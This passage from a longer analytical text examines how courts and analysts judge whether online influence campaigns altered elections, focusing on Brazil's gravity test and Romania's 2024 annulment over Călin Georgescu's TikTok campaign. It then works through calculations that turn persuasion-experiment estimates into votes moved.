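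On the day of the ruling, the federal police opened an investigation into suspected foreign interference, following an order by Supreme Court Justice Flávio Dino. Lourenço (2026) reports in *Meta Fined for Defying Brazilian Court Orders During Election Season* that the police would examine whether anyone had manipulated platform algorithms to help or harm candidates, and that the suspicions included Meta. Police can seek internal communications and question employees, so they are better able than a rival campaign to investigate intent.

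### What the gravity test solves

The main argument for the test is that it spares judges a question they usually cannot answer, such as how many of Bolsonaro's 57 million voters would have chosen differently without WhatsApp messages. The test also prevents a campaign from defending itself by saying that its large lead made its conduct harmless.

The test also applies to candidates who lose. Jair Bolsonaro lost the 2022 election, so there was no victory for a court to annul. In June 2023 the TSE still made him ineligible until 2030 for using an official meeting with foreign ambassadors to make unfounded attacks on the voting system. An outcome test would have had no purpose in that case. But if courts punished only successful abuse, a candidate who was behind in the polls would have little reason not to try it.

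However, "gravity" is a much vaguer standard than a number of votes. Two judges on the same court disagreed about which facts make mass messaging grave. A court may also overrule millions of voters who would have chosen the same candidate anyway, and bar that candidate from standing for eight years. Fachin accepted this consequence in his 2021 vote and promised that the court would impose sanctions in the next election even against the will of the majority. This power gives losing parties a strong reason to suspect judges of political motives, particularly if the same court also runs the election.

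Because the rule on beneficiaries means a candidate can lose office over abuse by strangers, an opponent or a foreign state could stage an obvious operation in the candidate's favour and wait for someone to discover it. Bell's own supporters, for example, could have created the 400 accounts that praised Archer. The trick could work under an outcome test only if the accounts won Archer thousands of votes, but under the gravity test a large and offensive operation might be enough even if it persuaded nobody.

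Judges can reduce this risk by giving more weight to the candidate's participation, as Salomão's fourth criterion allows. But the more they require it, the more the case depends on attribution, which is often the hardest part to prove. Where a candidate was not involved, they could also impose a lighter sanction, such as a fine on the people responsible. That would leave the winner in office, though, and a party that expected to benefit from anonymous help might consider the fine worth paying.

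## Romania: an election annulled over an online campaign

Under Romanian election law, the Constitutional Court may annul a presidential vote if fraud affected who won or who qualified for the runoff. On 2 December 2024, the judges found no such fraud and confirmed the first-round result. Four days later they annulled it because of an online campaign for the leading candidate, Călin Georgescu, without applying the law's test of whether the outcome was affected.

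### From the first round to the annulment

If no candidate wins a majority, the top two go through to a runoff. Georgescu ran without a party, took part in no televised debates and campaigned almost entirely online, where he praised Vladimir Putin and criticised NATO and the European Union. Three candidates led the official results of the first round:

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Călin Georgescu, nationalist independent | 2,120,401 | 22.94% |
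| Elena Lasconi, centre-right | 1,772,500 | 19.18% |
| Marcel Ciolacu, Social Democrat and prime minister | 1,769,760 | 19.15% |

Lasconi beat Ciolacu for a place in the runoff by only 2,740 votes, while Georgescu finished 350,641 votes ahead of Ciolacu. The next section gives the number of votes an operation would have had to change in each case.

Most of the dates below appear in the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) and in Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024), by the constitutional lawyer Bianca Selejan-Gutan.

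| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | Romanians vote in the first round |
| 28 November | The Supreme Council of National Defence, which the president chairs, reports cyberattacks and says that TikTok favoured one candidate, whom it does not name |
| 2 December | After a recount, the Constitutional Court confirms the result in Decision 31 |
| 4 December | President Klaus Iohannis publishes declassified intelligence notes |
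| 5 December | The court announces that it will not examine new complaints until after the runoff |
| 6 December | The court opens a case on its own initiative and annuls the election in Decision 32 |
| 8 December | Planned date of the runoff |

In Decision 31, the judges ruled on a complaint from a losing candidate, Cristian Terheș, who had alleged illegal online campaigning, automated accounts and invalid votes. According to IFES, they found only minor administrative errors and stressed that an annulment requires clear evidence of fraud or irregularities that could change the ranking. They did not ask for the intelligence that the Council had discussed four days earlier, which Verfassungsblog notes might have been relevant.

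### The TikTok accounts

The longest account of the campaign is *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024), by the Romanian Intelligence Service, the country's domestic intelligence agency. It describes a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. According to the note, 797 of them were created in 2016 and had done almost nothing until 11 November.

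Each account had its own internet address, which the agency took as a sign of deliberate concealment. But 25,000 genuine supporters would mostly have separate addresses too. The agency did not explain how it had identified the network. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), a paper on researchers' access to platform data, notes that the agencies were unclear about how they had investigated TikTok.

There is better evidence of coordination on Telegram, where subscribers to a channel called @propagatorcg received instructions on what to post, which hashtags and emoji to use, and how to edit videos so that TikTok would treat them as original. TikTok told the Romanian authorities that 1,183 accounts had used the hashtag #CG11 in all their videos. Only 76 of these were new accounts that existed solely to promote Georgescu, and TikTok associated most of the others with real people who had volunteered.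 Another 83 accounts left 2,912 comments with a distinctive string of emoji, but 23 percent came from Georgescu's official account.

The channel had 1,088 subscribers on election day and 5,005 a week later, so most of them joined after he had won. The viewing figures have the same problem. The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note* ranks Georgescu's hashtags ninth in the world between 13 and 26 November, a period that includes two days after the vote. The ministry also wrote that it had found no artificial amplification on TikTok up to 24 November, and that views had surged into the hundreds of millions only after 25 November. The intelligence service and the ministry therefore contradicted each other about the weeks before the vote, in notes the president published on the same day.

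The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) reported that, according to TikTok, the accounts had not grown organically, but the people behind them were basically coordinated volunteers running a "mass guerrilla political campaign". If so, the accounts were coordinated but not inauthentic, unless someone was secretly paying the volunteers.

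In the first note, the Romanian Intelligence Service also claimed that the TikTok campaign had "managed to ensure" Georgescu's victory, citing opinion polls. He had less than 1 percent in polls between 30 October and 5 November, 6.2 percent between 15 and 20 November, and 10.6 percent on 20 and 21 November. The timing fits the claim that TikTok caused the rise, but the last of these polls missed more than half of the support he received three days later. The earlier ones may have missed some too, so the polls cannot establish when his rise began. The agency had no comparison between voters who had seen the campaign and voters who had not.

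### The paid influencers

The interior ministry described a second campaign, in which about 130 TikTok accounts with roughly 8 million followers combined were paid to publish videos about the qualities of an ideal president. The influencers followed a script and used the hashtag #echilibrusiverticalitate, meaning "balance and verticality", but did not name a candidate. Other accounts, some apparently fake, then filled the comments with Georgescu's name.

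The influencers earned about 390 lei (€78) per 20,000 followers through FameUp, a Romanian marketing platform. Most did not label their videos as advertising. According to the Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs, most did not know they were promoting a particular candidate, and many deleted their videos when they found out.

This is good evidence of hidden paid campaigning but weaker evidence of exposure. The videos had between 1,000 and 500,000 views each, and someone who watched one without opening the comments would not have seen Georgescu's name.

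The ministry did not know who had placed the order. It said the company in the records was possibly fake and had since disappeared. It nevertheless called the campaign identical to "Brother next to Brother", a campaign that had targeted Ukraine before the invasion and that the ministry attributed to Russia. In both, an anonymous organiser paid small influencers, gave them precise instructions and claimed to be encouraging people to vote. Scripts, hashtags and payment by audience size are also normal in influencer marketing, so the resemblance did not show who the customer was. Within three weeks, journalists reported that the customer was a Romanian party.

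### The undeclared money

Georgescu told the electoral authority that he had spent nothing on his campaign. But TikTok confirmed that a Romanian programmer, Bogdan Peșchir, had paid $381,000 between 24 October and 24 November to users who promoted Georgescu. Peșchir paid them through TikTok's system for sending gifts to livestreamers. Some of the payments came after the campaign had legally ended.

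This is the strongest evidence in the notes because it comes from the company that processed the payments and shows who made them. The Romanian Intelligence Service gave a larger total for Peșchir's donations on TikTok, over €1 million, but didn't give dates, so that total may include payments unrelated to the election.

The notes do not show that Georgescu asked for the money or knew about it, nor do they trace it to a foreign state. But the agency reported some details that are reasons to investigate further. It said that Peșchir lived beyond the apparent means of his company and had worked for cryptocurrency firms whose part-owner had emigrated to South Africa. It also said that FA Agency, which presented itself as a South African company, had offered influencers €1,000 to share a pro-Georgescu video.

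Critics and defenders have both misdescribed this evidence. Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025), a hostile opinion piece, says the documents do not suggest foreign funding, which overlooks FA Agency's offer. On the other side, Verfassungsblog's *A Troubling Triumph in Romania* (2024), by Miles Maftean, says declassified reports revealed more than 600,000 bots and €50 million in cryptocurrency from a Russian network. Neither figure appears in the notes from the interior ministry or the two intelligence services. Romania Insider's *Romanian authorities reveal massive financing for pro-Russian presidential candidate Calin Georgescu* attributes the €50 million figure to outside experts' estimate.

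### The cyberattacks and the question of Russia

In its second note, the Romanian Intelligence Service reported more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems, from computers in over 33 countries. On 19 November, attackers broke into a map server belonging to the Permanent Electoral Authority. Login details for election websites later appeared on Russian cybercrime platforms. The agency thought the scale and methods pointed to a state, but wrote that it had no clear data on the attacker or the impact on the election.

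The Special Telecommunications Service, which records turnout and centralises the results, said it had blocked every attack it detected. Spotmedia's *Conflict between SRI and STS regarding the cybersecurity of elections* treats the two accounts as contradictory and reports that officials had still not resolved the conflict a month after the annulment. Both accounts could be true of different systems, since the map server belonged to the electoral authority. In any case, Romanians vote on paper, and the recount had just confirmed the ranking.

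The evidence that Russia directed the TikTok campaign is thin. The Foreign Intelligence Service's *Analysis of national security risks* (2024) explains why Russia regards Romania as an enemy and how it has interfered elsewhere, but does not mention Georgescu. The document is an extract from a longer classified note, so the agency may have known more. TikTok had found accounts linked to the Russian outlet Sputnik that targeted Romania and Moldova, but the domestic intelligence agency did not say how many there were or connect them to the main campaign.

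The same agency credited the accounts' success to a very good digital marketing company. In the same list, it wrote that a state actor had "allegedly" coordinated them, but it gave no evidence for this. The American case against Doppelganger relied on invoices, login records and meeting notes, and the Romanian notes contain nothing comparable.

### The reasoning of Decision 32

The Constitutional Court of Romania's *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024) is ten pages long and unanimous. The judges took up the case on their own initiative, so no challenger bore the burden of proof, and they decided it the same day.

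The judges first addressed their power to act. Article 146(f) of the constitution requires the court to ensure that presidential elections follow the correct procedure and to confirm the results. The judges held that they should not read this power narrowly, because they are also the guardians of the constitution. In October, they had used a similarly broad reading to exclude another nationalist, Diana Șoșoacă, over her statements. A judge who dissented from that decision objected that the court was inventing conditions for candidates.

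The judges then made four main findings about the campaign:

1. Voters had not chosen freely. One candidate had benefited from aggressive promotion that evaded election law and exploited social media algorithms, and his material lacked the legally required labels.
2. The candidates had not had equal opportunities. The extra exposure of one candidate had reduced the online exposure of the others in direct proportion.
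3. The funding was not transparent. A declared budget of zero contradicted both the intelligence notes and the common knowledge that campaigns cost money.
4. The use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence had been neither transparent nor lawful.

The funding argument is the most convincing, because the judges could compare a signed declaration with payments that TikTok had confirmed. But they did not establish that Peșchir's payments legally counted as Georgescu's spending. They concluded that the breach raised "suspicions" about the fairness of the election.

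To assess the argument about equal opportunities, the court needed to know how many people had seen each candidate's posts, but none of the notes contains those figures. According to the intelligence service, TikTok had failed to mark Georgescu's videos as a candidate's content, so its filters restricted his rivals' posts but not his. TikTok called this categorically false. The claim of a "directly proportional" reduction also assumes that every view for Georgescu would otherwise have gone to another candidate rather than to a video unrelated to the election.

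The judges' claims about artificial intelligence have the least support. They mentioned AI several times without giving an example of its use. The interior ministry and the domestic intelligence agency did not describe any AI-generated text, image or voice in the campaign, and the foreign intelligence service discussed only Russia's general use of such tools. The judges may have meant TikTok's recommendation algorithm, but they did not say so. Much of this part of the decision relies on a declaration about elections and AI that the Venice Commission adopted the same day.

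In Decision 32, the judges asserted that the campaign had distorted the will of the voters, but they did not estimate how many votes it had changed. The only figure they gave about the campaign was the budget of zero lei. They did not mention the 25,000 accounts, the $381,000 or the cyberattacks, and they did not name Georgescu, TikTok or Russia. They also did not discuss the gap between second and third place or cite Article 52 of the election law, which contains the test based on the candidates' ranking that they had applied on 2 December.

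Bell could have used this reasoning against Archer without calculating a decisive margin. Undeclared money and unlabelled posts would have sufficed if the judges considered them serious enough. Brazil's gravity test is similar, but a Brazilian court would have examined whether a particular candidate should lose office. The Romanian judges cancelled the whole electoral process, including the candidates' registrations and the runoff votes that Romanians abroad had already cast.

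The judges also kept President Iohannis in office until his successor took the oath. His term was due to end on 21 December, and the constitution expressly allows an extension only by law, in a war or catastrophe. They relied on a different clause, under which a president serves until the next one is sworn in. *The Annulment of the 2024 Romanian Presidential Election* (2025), a law journal article, places the decision between guarding the constitution and judicial overreach.

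### The defence of the annulment, and its limits

In the Verfassungsblog article, Maftean defends the decision as "militant democracy", the idea that a democracy may restrict those who use its freedoms to undermine it. On this view, the court did not need to wait for proof that a hidden campaign had succeeded. The argument is stronger if a foreign state was responsible, because outsiders have no right to take part in the election. But the notes had not established that a foreign state was responsible, and the judges did not claim that they had. Maftean himself worries that the annulment gave Georgescu's supporters a powerful grievance.

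The judges did not estimate how many votes the campaign changed, or discuss whether the known payments and accounts could plausibly have produced a lead of 350,641 votes over third place. A better defence of the court is that TikTok held the records of who had seen what, so nobody could expect an exact count of changed votes, but that does not explain either omission.

Defenders can also argue that the court had little time. The runoff was two days away when it ruled, and voting abroad had begun. If Georgescu had won on 8 December, the judges would have had to consider removing a president-elect, which would have been far more contentious than cancelling a first round. However, the court caused some of the time pressure itself. It confirmed the result on 2 December without asking for the notes, and on 5 December it had been willing to wait until after the runoff.

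The judges relied on published documents, so critics who complain of secret evidence are partly wrong. But the agencies published their conclusions without the underlying data. Georgescu could read that 25,000 accounts had supported him but could not find out which ones. IFES also asks whether partially disclosed evidence can meet the high standard that an annulment requires.

The lack of a hearing is harder to defend. Although the judges were cancelling an election rather than convicting a person, they found that a candidate had broken campaign finance law, and everyone knew which candidate they meant. He had no chance to challenge the payments, explain his relationship with Peșchir or question the agencies. Even a one-day hearing might have exposed the contradiction between the intelligence service's and the interior ministry's accounts of amplification before the vote.

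The most serious objection to the ruling is that the court made no finding on causation. Under the Venice Commission's standard, the court had to explain why the result was in doubt, though it did not have to prove that Georgescu would otherwise have failed to qualify. Its reasoning does not show whether it would have ruled differently if he had led by two million votes or finished fifth.

The politicians' reactions mostly followed their interests. Lasconi, who lost her place in the runoff, called the decision illegal. Ciolacu, who got another chance, called it "the only correct solution", as European Interest reports.

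### The hashtag campaign that a rival party paid for

Two weeks after the annulment, the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, then part of the government, had paid for the influencer campaign. Snoop's source was an official at the tax authority, which had followed the party's spending. According to Euronews (2024), the agency Kensington Communication had chosen the 130 influencers for the party, and their videos received 2.4 million views.

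The party's original hashtag was #echilibrusiseriozitate ("balance and seriousness"). bne IntelliNews' *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals* reports that someone replaced it with #echilibrusiverticalitate on FameUp, and that Georgescu's supporters then used the new version. In Spotmedia's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*, the agency, Kensington, denies promoting him or changing the hashtag and says it will file a criminal complaint.

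The report badly weakens the interior ministry's comparison of the campaign's method with Russia's, because a Romanian party had ordered the campaign through a Romanian platform. But it does not explain who changed the hashtag or who organised the comments that named Georgescu, and these may have been different people. Perhaps his supporters noticed a popular campaign about an unnamed ideal president and filled in his name.

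The judges could not have known this on 6 December. But by deciding in a day, they ruled before learning who had paid, which the tax authority needed only a couple of weeks to discover.

### What TikTok and VIGINUM added

TikTok's later disclosures confirm that large networks of fake accounts were active, but make it less clear whom they helped. In early December 2024, the company told the European Parliament that it had removed two "very small" networks. It eventually reported six covert networks aimed at Romania for the period from September to December. InfoRadar (2025), a Romanian defence ministry site, says that these networks supported several candidates, Georgescu in particular, and that TikTok removed the largest only after the first round.

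That network had 27,199 accounts. This is close to the intelligence service's figure of 25,000 but doesn't confirm it, because the descriptions of the networks differ. TikTok said its network mainly promoted the nationalist party AUR and supported Georgescu only "to a lesser extent". AUR's candidate, George Simion, competed with Georgescu for similar voters and came fourth. CheckFirst's *Ads, Influence, and Democracy* (2024) found a similar pattern on Facebook, where a coordinated network mainly backed Simion. An estimate of the result without any covert activity would therefore also have to remove the help Simion received, and some of the voters he lost might have gone to Georgescu.

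The intelligence service's figure has also become a subject of political dispute in the United States. In February 2026, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published a statement in which TikTok told the European Commission that it had found no evidence of a network of 25,000 accounts tied to Georgescu's campaign. TikTok had an incentive to deny that the network existed, because the Commission was investigating the company, but it also had the account records. The Romanian agency has never published the evidence for its number.

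VIGINUM, the French government's agency against foreign digital interference, published *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* in February 2025. The report relies mainly on the Romanian notes, TikTok's reports and journalism, so it is not fully independent confirmation, but it explains the likely mechanism. Thousands of accounts repeated Georgescu's name and certain keywords in comments, often under other candidates' posts, which made the subject look popular and led TikTok to recommend videos about him to more people. The Romanian outlet Recorder tested the idea by using a few thousand fake accounts to give one TikTok account a million views and thousands of comments. TikTok soon began suggesting that account to real users.

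VIGINUM did its own technical work on FA Agency, whose website shared a server and a distinctive piece of code with another marketing site. That site's description was nearly identical to that of Gambling Media Group, which advertises online casinos. Job advertisements linked Gambling Media Group to Zlodei, a Ukrainian marketing firm at the same address in Kyiv, whose head had publicly supported Ukraine against Russia. This evidence does not support the idea that the offers to influencers came from Moscow, though it does not rule out a Russian client, since a commercial firm can work for anyone.

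VIGINUM concluded that the sponsor remained unknown and that a candidate's dominance online is not enough to explain votes for him. Press reports overstated these findings. For example, *France’s cyber agency warns TikTok manipulation could again hit Romania’s vote*, published before the 2025 runoff, presents VIGINUM's report as having uncovered a Russian operation that lifted Georgescu into first place.

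### The Commission's case against TikTok and the prosecutions

On 17 December 2024, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) reports that the Commission cited "serious indications" of foreign interference and would examine TikTok's advertising policies and recommendation systems.

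In May 2025, two Romanian members of the European Parliament, Barna and Vasile-Voiculescu, pressed the Commission on enforcement. Their *Inquiry on DSA enforcement* (2025) cites tests by the campaign group Global Witness, in which TikTok showed disproportionate amounts of far-right content to users with politically balanced interests. The tests took place before the 2025 election, so they provide little evidence about November 2024. The Commission can demand internal data that the Romanian court never had. But its case is about whether TikTok took adequate precautions, and it could fine the company without finding out who ran the campaign or whether it changed any votes.

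Romanian prosecutors charged Peșchir in 2025 with 265 counts of voter bribery, on the theory that his gifts on TikTok were payments for political support. In May 2025, VSquare reported that nobody had yet been able to prove the Russian influence the intelligence service had alluded to. A conviction would strengthen the court's finding about money, but each count concerns a payment to a TikTok user, not how viewers voted.

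The case against Georgescu concerns a separate matter, alleged actions against the constitutional order. Prosecutors indicted him in September 2025, together with Horațiu Potra, the leader of a group of mercenaries, and 20 others. On 6 August 2026, Romania's High Court allowed the trial to proceed, according to Dumitrescu (2026), in *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*. Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026) gives 9 September as the opening date and summarises the main accusation, that the two men discussed using people with military training to turn protests in Bucharest violent.

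They allegedly did so just after the annulment, so even a conviction cannot show that the annulment was justified. At the time of the indictment, the prosecutor general also blamed Russia for manipulating the campaign online, but the accusation about the protests does not depend on that claim.

The trial was still in its early stages on 28 September 2026, when Georgescu attended a second hearing (Stoian, 2026, *Călin Georgescu îl atacă pe Siegfried Mureșan*). A week earlier, the authorities had stopped him in traffic and detained him in a third criminal case (Ionescu and Hera, 2026, *În ce dosare penale mai este vizat Călin Georgescu*).

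### Strasbourg and the rerun

Georgescu applied to the European Court of Human Rights ten days after the annulment. He argued that the Romanian judges had relied on unsubstantiated accusations and had given him no chance to refute them. In February 2025, three of the European court's judges unanimously declared the application inadmissible.

The European Court of Human Rights did not examine the evidence. The Convention's right to free elections covers only the choice of a legislature, and the court found that the Romanian president has too little power over legislation to count as part of one. The right to a fair hearing did not apply either, because standing for president is a political right, not a civil one, and the annulment was not a criminal charge. The ruling therefore does not endorse Decision 32, although it left Georgescu without a remedy in Strasbourg.

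A Romanian voter then asked an appeal court in Ploiești to cancel Decision 32. A judge there cancelled it in April 2025, but the High Court overturned that ruling within days.

On 9 March 2025, Romania's Central Electoral Bureau barred Georgescu from the rerun. His supporters then clashed with police, as *The digital Trojan Horse in Romania's elections* (Lolomadze, 2025) describes. The Constitutional Court upheld the ban on 11 March.

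Simion, who had Georgescu's support, won 41 percent in the new first round on 4 May. In the runoff on 18 May he lost to Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, by 46.4 to 53.6 percent.

Neither result shows what would have happened in November without the TikTok campaign. Simion's 41 percent was more than the 36.8 percent he and Georgescu had won together in 2024, which suggests that nationalist support did not depend on one covert campaign. But some people may have voted for Simion out of anger at the annulment, and others may have first heard of Georgescu through the accounts the court had objected to.

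## From exposure to votes: a worked calculation

To estimate how many votes an operation changed, an analyst multiplies two numbers:

net votes moved = voters exposed × average effect on vote choice

If Archer's fake accounts reached 200,000 voters and won over 1 in every 100 of them, they moved 2,000 votes. Both inputs are hard to find. Platforms hold the exposure figures, and researchers usually have to take the persuasion rate from experiments on other people in other elections. Howard's estimate of 800,000 Brexit votes had weak evidence for both inputs.

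### What happens when campaigns contact voters

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), Kalla and Broockman combined 40 existing American field experiments with nine of their own. In most of these experiments, a campaign chose at random which voters to contact by mail, phone, advertising or a visit. Researchers then compared how the contacted and uncontacted groups voted.

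In the existing studies, contact during the last two months before a general election raised a candidate's vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. That is about one voter in 800, or about one in 175 at the upper end of that interval. The nine new studies averaged zero. They tested door-to-door canvassing, so the voters had certainly received the message.

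The effects were larger in two situations. When contact came more than two months before the election, it moved voting intentions by about 2 points in surveys taken immediately afterward. In studies that included a later survey, this effect had disappeared by election day. Effects were also larger where party labels didn't distinguish the choices on the ballot, averaging 3.23 points on ballot measures and 4.51 points in primaries, where the candidates belong to the same party.

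Kalla and Broockman argue that a party label already settles the choice for most voters, and that by election day they have heard whatever else they want to know. The first reason applies less to Romania, where Georgescu had no party. Only two of the review's experiments near a general election tested online advertisements, and neither was precise enough to exclude an effect of 3 points. The review also leaves out effects that reach voters through news coverage.

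### Experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues tested the effect of whole platforms instead of single messages in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024). They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid a randomly chosen 27 percent $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for one week.

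The researchers scored a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026, with an interval from −0.046 to −0.005. The interval excludes zero, but the researchers had tested many outcomes. After they adjusted for that, the result narrowly missed the threshold they had set in advance. Leaving Instagram had no significant effect on votes, and leaving either platform had almost no effect on turnout.

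A change of 0.026 would result if 1.3 percent of the participants had switched from Trump to Biden. (The paper gives the figure as 1.3 percent of Trump voters, but its scoring implies 1.3 percent of all participants.) This is a small effect for five extra weeks without Facebook, and a covert operation is only a tiny part of what people see there. An operation's effect could still be larger than this, because material favouring Trump and material favouring Biden may have largely cancelled out, and someone whom Facebook had persuaded in August would not necessarily change back in October.

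The same project also removed all political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues found no detectable effect on any of their main outcomes among 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. They also converted their estimate into votes per 1,000 advertisement views, which makes it easier to apply elsewhere. They got 0.35 votes when they counted presidential advertisements broadly and 0.93 when they counted them narrowly, but neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

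### Experiments on feeds and influencers

More recent experiments have found clearer effects, but mostly on attitudes. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to use either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current events. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party allegiance did not change.

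Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that this was likely because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. An experiment that only removes an exposure can therefore miss its lasting effects, and the two Meta experiments have this weakness.

Two teams used browser extensions to reorder people's feeds during the 2024 presidential campaign. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, moved hostile political posts up or down for 1,256 users of X over ten days. Seeing fewer such posts made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tried five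 ranking methods on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months. Together, the methods narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by about 1.5 degrees and reduced an overall index of polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations.

The closest match to Romania's influencer campaign is an experiment by Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five left-leaning creators on TikTok, Instagram or YouTube from August to December 2024. The strongest encouragement was a quiz every two weeks that paid $20 for correct answers about the creators' videos. Participants' policy views moved by about 0.1 standard deviations relative to those of people who followed non-political creators. Those assigned mainly political creators also became several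 percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. Turnout did not change.

An effect of several points is far larger than the average effect of campaign contact and is good evidence that influencers can change votes. But these participants watched 11 to 15 extra videos from each creator and had a financial incentive to remember them. A Romanian who scrolled past one video about an ideal president had much less exposure.

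### Why a change in attitude is not a vote

Suppose every voter has a score from 0 to 100 for how much they prefer Archer to Bell, and votes for Archer if it is above 50. A campaign that adds two points to every score changes only the votes of people who started between 48 and 50. They might be 4 percent of the electorate in a race between two little-known candidates, and half a percent in a race between two familiar parties. The same shift in attitude could therefore change eight times as many votes in the first race as in the second.

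Some of the attitudes in these experiments are also only loosely related to how people vote. A Democrat who feels two degrees warmer towards Republicans will usually still vote for a Democrat. In a summary of the X experiment, the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues change faster than political identities, which may take more than a few weeks to shift. Conversely, in the experiment that paid people to leave Facebook, reported votes moved slightly, but opinions of Trump did not change significantly.

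Analysts should therefore use measured effects on votes, even if they come from older studies or less similar settings. Most of these studies still rely on people reporting how they voted, because ballots are secret.

### From a range to a probability

A single figure for the effect gives a single number of votes, which conceals how uncertain the estimate is. An analyst can instead treat the effect as a normal distribution (a bell-shaped curve) around the estimate and calculate how much of it lies above the level needed to change the result:

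1. Divide the votes needed by the voters exposed, to get the required effect.
2. Divide the width of the 95 percent confidence interval by 3.92, to get the standard error.
3. Subtract the estimated effect from the required one and divide by the standard error.
4. Look up the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds that number.

In the invented election, at least 5,001 of the 200,000 exposed voters must have switched, an effect of 2.5 points. The general-election estimate is 0.13 points with a standard error of 0.21, so the required effect is 11 standard errors above the estimate, and the probability that the operation had an effect that large is practically zero. With the ballot-measure estimate of 3.23 points and a standard error of 0.92, the probability is 79 percent. Bell's claim goes from hopeless to probable because the expert chose a different set of past elections for comparison,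 without any new fact about the 400 accounts.

### Which Romanian result changed?

In Romania, the number of votes needed depends on which result the operation is supposed to have changed and on what the voters would have done without it.

| Claim | Fewest votes | If the voters would otherwise have stayed at home |
|---|---|---|
| It decided that Lasconi, not Ciolacu, came second | 1,371, all switched from Ciolacu to Lasconi | 2,741, all for Lasconi |
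| It put Georgescu in first place | 173,951, all from Lasconi | 347,902 |
| It put Georgescu in the runoff | 232,848, split almost evenly between Lasconi and Ciolacu | 350,642 |

The figure in the last row is more than half of Georgescu's 350,641-vote lead over Ciolacu because Georgescu had to fall behind both Ciolacu and Lasconi to miss the runoff. If 175,321 of his voters had chosen Ciolacu instead, Ciolacu would have overtaken him, but Georgescu would still have finished ahead of Lasconi and reached the runoff. The fewest switches that would have kept him out are 115,054 to Lasconi and 117,794 to Ciolacu.

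Finishing first rather than second had no legal consequence, since the top two both qualified. Finishing second rather than third did, but a campaign for Georgescu could change who came second only by taking more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi. If it took 100,000 from each, their order stayed the same, and if it took more from Lasconi, she would have beaten Ciolacu by a wider margin without it.

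The following calculation rests on three assumptions, none of which anyone has measured:

- The covert campaign reached 3 million voters, about a third of those who cast a valid vote.
- Of the votes it won for Georgescu, the share that came from Ciolacu was 10 percentage points higher than the share that came from Lasconi. It then had to win more than 27,400 votes to cost Ciolacu second place.
- Its average effect resembled one of the three American averages.

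| Assumed effect, in percentage points | Cost Ciolacu second place | Put Georgescu in the runoff: 232,848 votes | Put Georgescu in the runoff: 350,642 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General elections: 0.13 (−0.29 to 0.55) | About 1 in 8,000 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Ballot measures: 3.23 (1.44 to 5.03) | 99% | Less than 1 in a million | Practically zero |
| Primaries: 4.51 (−1.40 to 10.42) | 88% | 14% | 1% |

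If the campaign reached 6 million voters instead, the probability that it put Georgescu in the runoff rises to between 33 and 58 percent with the effect from primaries, and to between 0.2 and 24 percent with the effect from ballot measures. It stays near zero with the effect from general elections, since the top of that effect's range would give only about 51,000 votes even if every voter had seen the material.

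The last row of the table is the least reliable. The average for primaries comes from seven estimates, including three between 18 and 42 points from one experiment with phone calls and personal visits. The most precise of the seven, for mail, is 1.4 points. At that rate, 3 million exposed voters would yield 42,000 votes. The confidence intervals also describe uncertainty about an average campaign, and a particular one could have been much better or worse. An unknown candidate with no party and an unusual message might well be easier to promote than the politicians in these experiments.

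Given these inputs, the campaign could plausibly have kept Ciolacu out of the runoff, but it probably did not put Georgescu in it unless it reached most of the electorate or was unusually persuasive. So the better argument under Romania's ranking test was that the campaign changed who took second place. But that argument is also fragile, because the 99 percent in the table becomes zero if the campaign took equal numbers of votes from Lasconi and Ciolacu.

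The influencer campaign that the National Liberal Party paid for is easier to assess, because its videos had a reported 2.4 million views. At the rates from the Meta advertising experiment, that many views would change one candidate's lead over another by about 840 to 2,200 votes, which is less than the 2,740 votes that separated Lasconi and Ciolacu. A video from a trusted creator may persuade more people than an advertisement does, but these videos did not name Georgescu.

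### Comparing places

Researchers can look for an effect in the election itself instead of borrowing an estimate from elsewhere. One way is to compare vote counts in areas where people saw a lot of the material with those in areas where they saw little. This method does not depend on what people say in surveys.

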